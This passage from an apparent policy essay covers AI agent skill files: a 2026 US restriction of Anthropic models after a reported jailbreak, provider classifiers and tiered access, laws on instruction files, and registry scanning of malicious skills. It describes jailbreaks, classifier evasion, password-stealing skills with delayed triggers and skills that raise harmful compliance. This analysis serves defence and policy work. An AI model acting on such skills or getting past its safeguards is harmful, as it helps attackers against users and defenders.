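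Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only minor, already known flaws and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix it.

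Anthropic replied that other models could do the same. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report could be obtained without Fable 5. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because a demonstration shows only some of what a model can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that thousands of hours of earlier testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The company had a strong commercial interest in that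 conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government's decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, as the body responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested the old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong.

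The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held for years that a foreigner who uses software on an American server but cannot download it has not received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the new reading novel and notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau may not already have had that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

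The government lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

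According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.

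### Restricting a model for what a prompt can elicit

Access to a hosted model can be cut off quickly. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and announced the shutdown the same day. If the jailbreak had given the public a new way to attack hospitals or power stations, shutting the model down that fast could have prevented a lot of harm.

The shutdown was also a blunt response. The report concerned one way of getting one kind of help, but users also lost everything else the models did, from debugging to drafting contracts. Nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous, too. The order targeted foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, a Canadian programmer would have lost access while an American criminal kept it.

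Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop all frontier companies from releasing new models. It suspects that no provider can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a rule against any model that people can misuse with some prompt would ban every model. A more workable test is how much the prompt adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. By that test, the published evidence did not justify the shutdown, though a better jailbreak of the same model might justify it.

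Anthropic's main fix was to train a separate classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the behavior in Amazon's report. This didn't involve retraining Fable 5, and the company says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government had restricted the whole model, but this fix only filtered the text going in and out.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

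- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily someone can find it

A jailbreak packaged as a skill could score high on the last two criteria. Its author might have spent weeks on the wording, but a stranger could install the file and get it to work on the first try. If the file is in a public registry, anyone can find it with a search. The first criterion would still keep the overall score down if the skill gave no more help than a weaker model already gives.

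### What a hosted provider can do

When an agent uses a hosted model, it sends the provider's servers its context, including the text of any skill it has loaded. The provider therefore receives the instructions together with the task, while a registry has only the skill file.

Providers can screen the text sent to their models. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a potentially harmful hacking request to Fable 5, it blocks it, tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and gave Fable 5 a much larger one than any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may therefore unlock only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were this minor.

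A provider can also log requests and look for patterns across them, which helps when an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. It can suspend an account or ask for proof of identity for sensitive work. A popular skill should be fairly easy to recognise because the same wording will arrive from many accounts. However, rewriting the file would defeat an exact match.

Providers don't always see a skill's full contents or know who is using the model. An agent may load only part of a skill, and a script can run on the user's computer without its code entering the model's context, so the provider might see only the command that started the script and the result. A request may also come through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that their foreign staff may be using a restricted model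 indirectly, through internal tools or agents. The provider may then know which company is paying but not which person wrote the prompt.

Intent is even harder to detect, because a security team and a criminal can submit the same code and ask for its flaws. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this by posing as legitimate testers. Suspending an account may not stop a determined group for long, since it can open new ones, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest.

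Monitoring also reduces privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Fable customers for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it admits "carries real costs for us with customers". A company's prompts may contain unreleased code, and its private skills may describe exactly how it does business, so storing this data longer gives a thief more to steal. Security researchers also have reason to worry about the promise to report malicious activity, because their normal work can look like an attack and a mistaken report could draw official attention to them.

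False alarms also hurt legitimate users most. Anthropic says the classifier it added in June flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer whose request is flagged loses time or gets an answer from a weaker model, while a criminal may switch to a model with no filter.

### Tiered access and who pays for it

Tiered access reduces this problem by giving trusted users a less restricted model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two such tiers. The public gets the model with safeguards, while vetted defenders get more of its hacking ability so they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. A skill for finding flaws can then be fully useful in the trusted tier, even if classifiers block much of it in the public one.

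In June the government started to influence who got into the trusted tier. The list it approved on the 26th had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That month OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers can give officials access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies which avoid this process now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, so the process may be less voluntary in practice.

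Whoever draws up the access list decides which defenders get help. Large companies that run important infrastructure are obvious choices, but small companies need protection too. Axios cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those involved exploiting a software flaw. Foreign defenders had even less say. Some European politicians called Washington's power to shut off the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

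The security investor Phil Venables told Axios that companies without Mythos could find plenty of bugs with GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini. This is reassuring for defenders without access, but attackers can use those models too. Since cheap models can already find many flaws, restricting that ability mostly inconveniences people who want to fix them. The argument for tiered access is stronger for exploit writing, because the strongest models are far ahead at it and attackers need it more than most defenders do. Some defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and they most need a place in the trusted tier.

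### Open-weight models and the size of the gap

These provider controls do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model privately. No company receives the prompt, so none can screen or log it. There is no account to suspend, and the user can remove many of the model's built-in safeguards. If the user rents a computer to run the model, the cloud company may know who is paying, but that check is absent when the user owns the hardware.

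An attacker who can't use a hosted model will try the best open-weight one. The value of restricting the hosted model therefore depends on how much better it does the attacker's task when both models have the best available instructions. Suppose an attack needs an agent that scores at least 60 on some test. With the best public skill, the restricted model scores 66 and the open-weight model scores 54, so the restriction prevents the attack. It would no longer do so if somebody wrote a better skill that raised the open-weight model's score to 62, or if a new open-weight model scored 62 with the old skill.

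Better instructions can widen the gap between weaker and stronger models, as curated skills did for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on SkillsBench. A skill that suits frontier models may help access-restricted models most, which would make access control more valuable for a while. The worst case for access control is a skill written or repaired specifically for a strong open-weight model.

For most abilities, then, restricting a model delays wider access. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued similarly in 2025 that a staged spread of advanced models would let people understand the risks and develop protections first. The length of the delay depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up, which can differ between tasks. In the British and American tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest models at exploit writing, which suggests that restricting that ability still had real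 value then. Repeating the comparison with the best available skills for every model would show how much of that gap better instructions can close.

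## Can the law restrict the files themselves?

Governments can restrict some skill files, but most existing laws apply only when someone intends harm or when a file serves one narrowly defined crime. American export rules exempt nearly everything published openly, and American courts haven't settled when the First Amendment protects instructions for a machine. No court seems to have ruled on a skill file yet. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a language model can reword a forbidden file in seconds.

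The difficult cases are harmful skills, which openly help someone hurt others. A malicious skill that secretly steals its user's passwords is already illegal under ordinary computer crime laws, and its author can hardly claim to be sharing ideas.

### The export exemption for published files

The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. The main exemption, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, currently covers unclassified software and technology that someone has made public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Posting a file on an open website is enough, so uploading a skill to a public registry takes it out of these controls, whatever it contains, unless one of two exceptions applies.

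Many skills never become public in this sense. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one "with no access controls", which rules out a company's private collection. A skill sold under terms that forbid the buyer to pass it on probably fails too, though a subscription open to anyone can qualify. Whether a skill that isn't public needs an export licence depends on its subject, destination and user. A private skill for handling invoices can go almost anywhere without one, but a skill for making centrifuge parts may need one.

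The first exception keeps some published encryption software subject to control. The second covers files posted online for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, if they are in a format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

Using the gun exception as a model for skills would be difficult, because it depends on whether a machine can act on the file directly, and that line is much harder to draw for an agent. A 3D printer can follow a file of movement commands but not a chapter on gunsmithing, whereas an agent connected to a printer might be able to work from either. A rule against text that an agent can use directly would cover a large part of any technical library.

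### What courts have decided about code

The leading American cases concern encryption, DVDs and guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the encryption and DVD cases before deciding the one about guns.

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a professor who had written an encryption program, challenged the rule. In 1999 a divided Ninth Circuit panel sided with him, finding that source code, the human-readable version of a program, was expressive when cryptographers used it to state ideas and check one another's work. The dissenting judge called such code "a building tool". The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never did, so the decision isn't a binding precedent.

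Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website, challenged the same export rules. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Because code also performs functions, the court chose a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law that burdens speech must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

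The DVD case was about DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected discs. Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, had posted it online, and film studios sued him under a law against distributing such tools. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another, but it still upheld the law. The court reasoned that the law applied to DeCSS because it could make a computer unlock a disc, and that this capacity was not speech.

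Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that could program a printer to make a gun. The company sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Under the ruling, judges deciding whether code is covered should consider its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it conveys. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law journal comment, calls this a new five-factor test.

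The court found that the company had never explained what its files were or how people used them, but it did not decide that gun files lack protection. Some of the files were plain text about assembling firearms or about gun laws, and Krause noted that New Jersey's statute doesn't restrict files about gun laws.

In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026), it argues that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, which is the latest entry on the docket (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

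### Is a skill speech or software?

People who write skills often describe them much as they would describe a textbook. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Introducing the Law Skills Hub* (2026), which announces a collection of legal skills, says that a skill "tries to preserve and apply process". GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* describes a skill distilled from thirty video lectures on scientific writing. If the lectures are speech, a written summary of their advice seems to be speech too.

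Software engineers describe the same files as a kind of program. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) argues that a skill is a software artefact, although its author has to evaluate an agent's behavior because conventional tests expect the same result every time. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) treats natural language in skills as a programming medium that lacks a formal language's grammar and predictability. Copyright lawyers have also noticed that people now control computers with ordinary words (Wolters Kluwer, *Prompts as code?*).

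Under Krause's factors, the answer could depend on what someone does with the file. Posting a skill so that other programmers can study and adapt it looks like the exchange of ideas in Bernstein and Junger. Loading it into an agent without reading it looks more like running a program. Krause also discusses older cases in which courts protected a book about mushrooms as "pure thought and expression" but treated an aeronautical chart as a product, like a compass. A prose skill has features of both, since it reads like the book and its user relies on it like the chart.

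The Second Circuit's 2000 decision in *Vartuli* suggests that writing instructions in plain words does not guarantee them protection as speech. A company sold a program that told currency traders when to buy and sell, and advised customers to follow it without using their own judgement. The court held that these commands were not protected speech, even though people read them, because customers were supposed to follow them as mechanically as a machine would. With a skill, an actual machine follows the instructions.

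*Machine Speech* (2013), a law review article, argues that American law already has an unofficial "functionality doctrine" that leaves governments free to regulate what a communication does. FIRE, a free-speech group, takes a broader view of speech rights. It argues that the First Amendment protects AI conversations because chatbot developers and users who write prompts have speech rights. FIRE was opposing laws that restrict chatbots, but its argument would apply at least as well to people who write and publish skills.

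The functionality argument is weaker for prose than it was for DeCSS. A court could separate what that program did to a disc from any idea it expressed. The words in a prose skill affect the agent through their meaning, so restricting the function also restricts the content. Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass.

Judges will therefore probably find that the First Amendment covers publishing a prose skill, but give less protection to any scripts in the folder. Some restrictions could still be constitutional, but the government would have to justify them and keep them narrow. Krause's ruling makes this prediction less certain, and the Supreme Court could change the test.

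### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 countries, not including China, to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member applies the agreed list through its own laws. In 2013 the members added items related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

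The members restricted the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The control on "technology", which here means technical information, caused most of the trouble. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 to apply the controls, security researchers objected that explaining a flaw often means explaining how to exploit it. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence to warn the company. Teams with staff in several countries feared that colleagues would need one to talk to each other.

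The department did not adopt its proposal, and American negotiators went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers sharing the information needed to deal with an attack. The United States issued its own rule in 2021, with further exceptions.

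Under the Wassenaar lists, a skill that guides an agent through writing exploits could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and a script that packages and delivers the exploits could count as controlled software. But the lists also exclude software and technology in the public domain, so the controls would not cover a skill in an open registry. They would still apply to some private dealings, such as a company selling its exploit-writing skills to a foreign security service.

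The members wanted to restrain sellers of surveillance tools, but their original text also covered the daily work of people who fix software, and the exemptions came four years later. Anyone drafting a law on hacking skills could make the same mistake.

### Laws that depend on purpose

Criminal law can avoid some of this by making liability depend on why a person made or shared a file. The five laws below differ in how much a prosecutor has to prove about that reason. The newest is Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, whose provisions on these offences were not yet in force in August.

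| Law | What it covers | What the person must intend or know | Fit with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p), United States | Information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction | Intends its use in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient does | Covers text, but not hacking |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Devices, including programs, designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intends its use in such a crime | Fits scripts, unclear for prose |
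| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A, UK | Any article, including electronic data | Intends its use in a computer crime or, for a supplier, believes that this is likely | Fits scripts and prose |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58, UK | Information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knows what kind of document it is; needs no terrorist purpose | Covers text |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 72, UK | Things made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images | No intent needed, but ignorance without cause for suspicion is a defence | Covers text |

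Section 842(p) is well suited to a skill for building a bomb, because it covers distributing information "by any means" and does not require a human reader. Proving intent is harder. Someone who posts the file to show off, without intending anyone to use it for violence, is not guilty. The skill's text may itself be evidence of intent, for instance if it includes instructions to pick crowded targets.

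The First Amendment does not prevent all liability for instructions meant to help someone commit a crime. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit let victims' relatives sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual that a killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it meant to help murderers, a concession that few people who write harmful skills will make.

The Budapest Convention is a treaty, so Article 6 takes effect only through the laws that member countries pass. The article excludes tools for authorised testing, and countries can opt out of most of it. Section 3A, the British version, covers any electronic data, so it can apply to a prose skill whether or not the skill counts as a program. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, can lawfully write a skill identical to a criminal's. But a tester who shares it in a forum full of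 criminals risks prosecution if they believe that someone there is likely to misuse it.

Section 58 is the broadest of the five because it makes possession a crime without proof of a terrorist purpose. The accused can offer a reasonable excuse, which may include journalism or academic research. In 2009 the House of Lords narrowed the offence to information that would give a terrorist practical help and that by its nature calls for an explanation, so a train timetable is not covered. A detailed attack skill could easily meet that standard. But if an agent searched a registry and downloaded such a file without its user's knowledge, the user should not be guilty, because the prosecution has to prove that the user knew they had the file.

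Parliament passed the 2026 Act in April, according to a guide for police by the law firm DWF (2026). The Act defines a "thing" to include "a program, information in electronic form and a service". A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the target as AI models that offenders have optimised to produce abuse images, but the definition seems wide enough to cover a skill written for the same purpose. An ordinary image-editing skill would fall outside it, even if misused, because its author didn't write it to produce such images.

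Another part of the Act extends an existing ban on possessing guides to child abuse so that it also covers guides to making child abuse images with AI. According to the factsheet, investigators found a guide of this kind in March 2023 that showed offenders how to use a mainstream image generator. That guide was written for people, but an agent could read the same text as a skill. The extended ban is probably the closest existing law to a ban on harmful instruction files.

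### The arguments over a narrow ban

An effective harmful skill could let someone with little training direct an agent through work that once required an expert. Supporters of restriction can argue that society gains little from open access to such a file and that waiting until a crime occurs may be too late. They can also point to the New Jersey case. Everytown Law, a gun-control group that supported the state in court, welcomes the court's distinction between code and inherently expressive writing, such as a musical score, in *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*.

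Opponents can reply that a skill is far closer to expressive writing than a printer file is. The practical objection is stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same skills as attackers. A company with lawyers could apply for permission to keep the relevant skills, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project would be more likely to delete them.

Such a law would also be hard to draft. New Jersey's law survived a vagueness challenge partly because it covers only files in the form of a digital model. A skill is an ordinary text file, so lawmakers would have to define it by what it does, which depends on the agent. The same skill can work in one scaffold and fail in another. If a law banned any skill that significantly increases an agent's ability to attack a network, the same file could be illegal with this year's AI model and legal with next year's, which might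 perform just as well without it. A ban based on the author's purpose would avoid that problem.

The case for a ban is strongest where almost nobody has a good reason to own the file. Child abuse images meet that condition, but the British Act still has defences for investigators and lets ministers authorise testing. Detailed instructions for turning a pathogen into a weapon may come close, since the few laboratories with a legitimate need could share them privately. Most hacking skills don't meet the condition, so laws based on intent suit them better than a ban on possession.

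### What a ban could still change

DeCSS kept circulating after the ruling. Programmers printed the code on T-shirts, and one rewrote the method as a long series of haiku. Skills are even easier to copy. *SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 47,094 skills on ClawHub, the largest open registry, which found that nearly 7,000 were exact copies republished under other authors' names. About a fifth of the catalogue consisted of near-duplicates. The registry kept no record of which skill came from which.

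A program can find exact copies of a banned file by comparing files, but a language model can change every sentence or translate the skill into another language while keeping the procedure. A model could also write a new skill after working through the task, as Claude did with the kernel-writing skill. The author of that version may never have seen the banned file. A prosecutor would then have to show that the new text falls under the law, which may require an expert and a set of tests.

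Hidden marks can survive some rewriting. Huang and colleagues describe a method that spreads small conditional instructions through a skill's sections. An agent using the skill ignores these instructions until an investigator sends a special query, which makes it include a coded phrase in its answer. Slightly different wording in each buyer's copy shows who leaked it. Across six models and three scaffolds, the method identified the right buyer 99.3% of the time. After someone paraphrased, shortened or reorganised the skill, the method still recognised the owner's mark at least 96% of the time on the open-weight models. The marks reduced the skills' usefulness by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 on those models.

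This helps an owner who has marked a file in advance and can query the agent that uses it. Someone who writes a harmful skill has no reason to mark it, so the method would do little to enforce a general ban. It could help protect dangerous files that already have a responsible owner, such as the attack skills a developer writes to test a model before release. If one leaked, the developer could find out whose copy it was.

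A ban would also stop businesses from selling the files openly, since they have something to lose. Hosts would have a reason to act on reports, because the British Act protects a host that unknowingly stored illegal material only if it removes the material promptly after learning of it. Police could arrest someone for supplying a skill before anyone used it, provided they could prove whatever the offence requires.

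Making a file harder to find has some value. In Liu and colleagues' tests on harmless tasks, agents gained little from a public collection that lacked the curated skills. This suggests that a casual offender who can't find the best skill would lose most of its benefit. A ban would do little more than slow down a determined group, which could get a copy privately or write its own.

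## What can skill registries check and remove?

Registries can catch most skills that secretly attack the people who install them, but only if someone sorts through many false alarms. They are less able to deal with harmful skills that do what they openly promise, because the same file can help a company's security team or a criminal. Other copies of a skill also stay in circulation after a registry removes it.

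### How skills spread

Some registries store skills, and others only list them. ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, hosts the files and can block downloads. SkillsMP and skills.sh link to files that authors keep elsewhere, mostly on GitHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub hosts most skills, while the marketplaces mainly help people find them.

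Companies also pass skills around internally. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Transurban, a toll-road company, download skills from public marketplaces, clone open-source projects that contain them, and copy files between internal projects. These files rarely go through the code review that the company's own software libraries receive.

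The number of skills has grown quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a crawl of SkillsMP found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and another found 73,193 a month later. By March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues had collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub.

These three numbers don't form a growth curve, because the last one covers four sources and a more thorough crawl may explain part of the jump between the first two. Duplicates are another problem. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded about 296,000 skills and discarded a fifth because another source had an identical copy, but a copy with one changed word still counted as a new skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP now lists more than four million skill files. That is four times Anthropic's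 October count of published skills, so the two figures must be counts of different things.

### Malicious skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and a similar site, skills.rest. Pattern matching, with help from a language model, flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and recorded what it did. They then manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills checked. A single actor was behind 54% of the malicious skills.

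The true number could be higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the unconfirmed candidates, most contained triggers that had not activated in that time. The number could also be lower. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and confirmed 95 as malicious, judging 34 to be benign and the rest risky or unclear. Liu and colleagues point out that the registries removed all 157, but a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have reported.

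In February 2026, attackers disguised hundreds of malicious skills as useful tools and uploaded them to ClawHub. Researchers called the campaign ClawHavoc. An audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills found 341 malicious ones, and *SkillSieve* (2026) attributes 335 of them to the campaign. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a later Cisco count of more than 800, about 20% of the registry. According to *SoK* (2026), ClawHub initially had no automated scanning and no way to verify where a skill came from.

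*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk, reports a lower rate of about 2%, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from several marketplaces. It also reports a critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills, though an author can introduce such a flaw without meaning harm.

The highest published rates of suspicious skills come from automatic labels. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) reports that available labels marked more than 30% of 26,502 ClawHub skills as suspicious or malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then compared 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them. Only 15, or 0.5%, were in projects that still looked suspicious. A skill that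 changes server settings may look alarming on its own but normal inside a project for managing servers. The comparison suggests that most of the labels were wrong, although 0.5% may be too low because an unsafe skill can be part of an ordinary-looking project.

### Harmful skills

In *HARMFULSKILLBENCH*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues counted 4,858 harmful skills among 98,440 listings on ClawHub and skills.rest (4.9%). The rate was 8.8% on ClawHub and 3.5% on skills.rest.

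The 21 categories used to decide what was harmful combine Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies. Fourteen cover prohibited uses, such as fraud and weapons development. The other seven cover uses such as medical and financial advice, which the policies allow only if a person reviews the result and the recipient knows AI was involved.

GPT-5.4 Mini read each skill's name, description and section headings, but not its full text, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1 in each category. The researchers averaged three rounds of scoring and counted a skill as harmful if its highest score was above 0.60. Two people then labelled a sample of 500 skills by hand. They judged 74% of the skills above the cut-off to be harmful, and the cut-off caught 92% of the skills they considered harmful. But every skill in the sample had scored at least 0.50, so this check can't be used to estimate how many harmful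 skills scored below that.

This definition of harm is broad. About a third of the 4,858 skills are in the advice categories. One such skill uses published clinical methods to estimate intensive-care patients' risk of death, and it counts as harmful because it does not require a clinician to check the answer. The more worrying categories include cyberattacks, with 1,134 skills, and weapons development, with 24.

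Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models would refuse harmful requests. They gave six models the same requests with and without a matching skill, and rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The average score rose from 0.27 without the skill to 0.47 with it. A registry therefore can't rely on models to reject the harmful skills it hosts.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are usually so rare that even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Take the count of 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and suppose a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 98,223:

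correct alarms = 0.95 × 157 ≈ 149

false alarms = 0.02 × 98,223 ≈ 1,964

The scanner raises about 2,100 alarms, of which about 7% are right. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 350 hours. Half of the alarms would be right only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about 0.15% of ordinary skills.

The same scanner's alarms would have been correct much more often on ClawHub in February, when 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. It would have flagged about 374 skills, 87% of them correctly. Registries could therefore reasonably block flagged skills automatically during an attack and return to human review afterwards.

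Real scanners make more mistakes than the one in this example. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published tests of six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The table gives the best overall result for five of them. The last column applies each scanner's error rates to the collection of 98,380 skills.

| Scanner | Registries that use it | Malicious skills caught (%) | Benign skills flagged (%) | Alarms that would be right (%) |
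|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill-scanner | SkillMD | 95.1 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 94.2 | 22.2 | 0.7 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 86.1 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| ClawHub's own rules | ClawHub | 7.4 | 0.0 | – |
| skill-vetter | None | 93.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because other researchers had mistaken some of the benign test skills for malicious ones, and ordinary skills should be easier to clear. But SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, so false alarms are common outside the test too. ClawHub's own rules never flagged a benign skill, but they missed more than 90% of the malicious ones.

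Scanners most often raised false alarms when a skill used passwords or local files for its normal work. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an access key to the company that had issued the key. Scanners that used a language model were generally more accurate than those with fixed rules alone. Running them cost between 0.04 cents and 55 cents per skill, or about $40 to $54,000 for the whole collection, and the more expensive ones were not more accurate. Human review is therefore likely to cost more than scanning.

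A second scanner can reduce that work if it makes different mistakes from the first. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compiles data on 67,453 ClawHub skill versions to study where scanners disagree. Test scores can also be misleading. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that detectors trained on one set of skills flagged too many harmless ones from unfamiliar sources. Existing scanners raised fewer false alarms on skills from those sources, but mostly by missing more malicious ones.

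### Permissions, signatures and other checks

A phone app has to ask before it can use the camera, but skills have no equivalent requirement. The optional tools field in a skill's header only lets the agent use the listed tools without asking permission. The agent can still use unlisted tools, and the field can't be used to declare that a skill reads passwords.

In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues published a study of how authors use the field that lists a skill's tools, based on 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any tools, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. About half of all the listings appeared able to run commands on the user's computer. Of the 1,621 skills with the most far-reaching access (the top two exposure levels), 1,306 showed no sign of bad intent and had a benign verdict, though an agent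 could still do a lot of damage with one of these by mistake.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that a registry or an outside assessor should work out each skill's capabilities from its files, then attach a signed profile to that exact version. They have not built such a system. Most of them work at Metano Labs, which makes the scanner they used, and nobody outside the company has checked the scanner's labels. When they reran the scanner on a small sample, it gave the same verdict only 84% of the time.

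A digital signature can show which account published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the publisher is honest. Signatures would help against impersonation, which the most prolific actor in Liu and colleagues' data used, but only if the registry had verified who owned each signing account.

Version pinning means installing one exact version of a skill and accepting no changes until someone has checked them. Many skills change. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers 750,898 recorded changes to 84,200 skills on GitHub, though the sample was deliberately limited to skills with several revisions. Pinning protects users if someone else takes over a trusted author's project. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects, containing 121 listed skills, that outsiders could have taken over. However, a pinned skill also misses security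 fixes until someone approves them.

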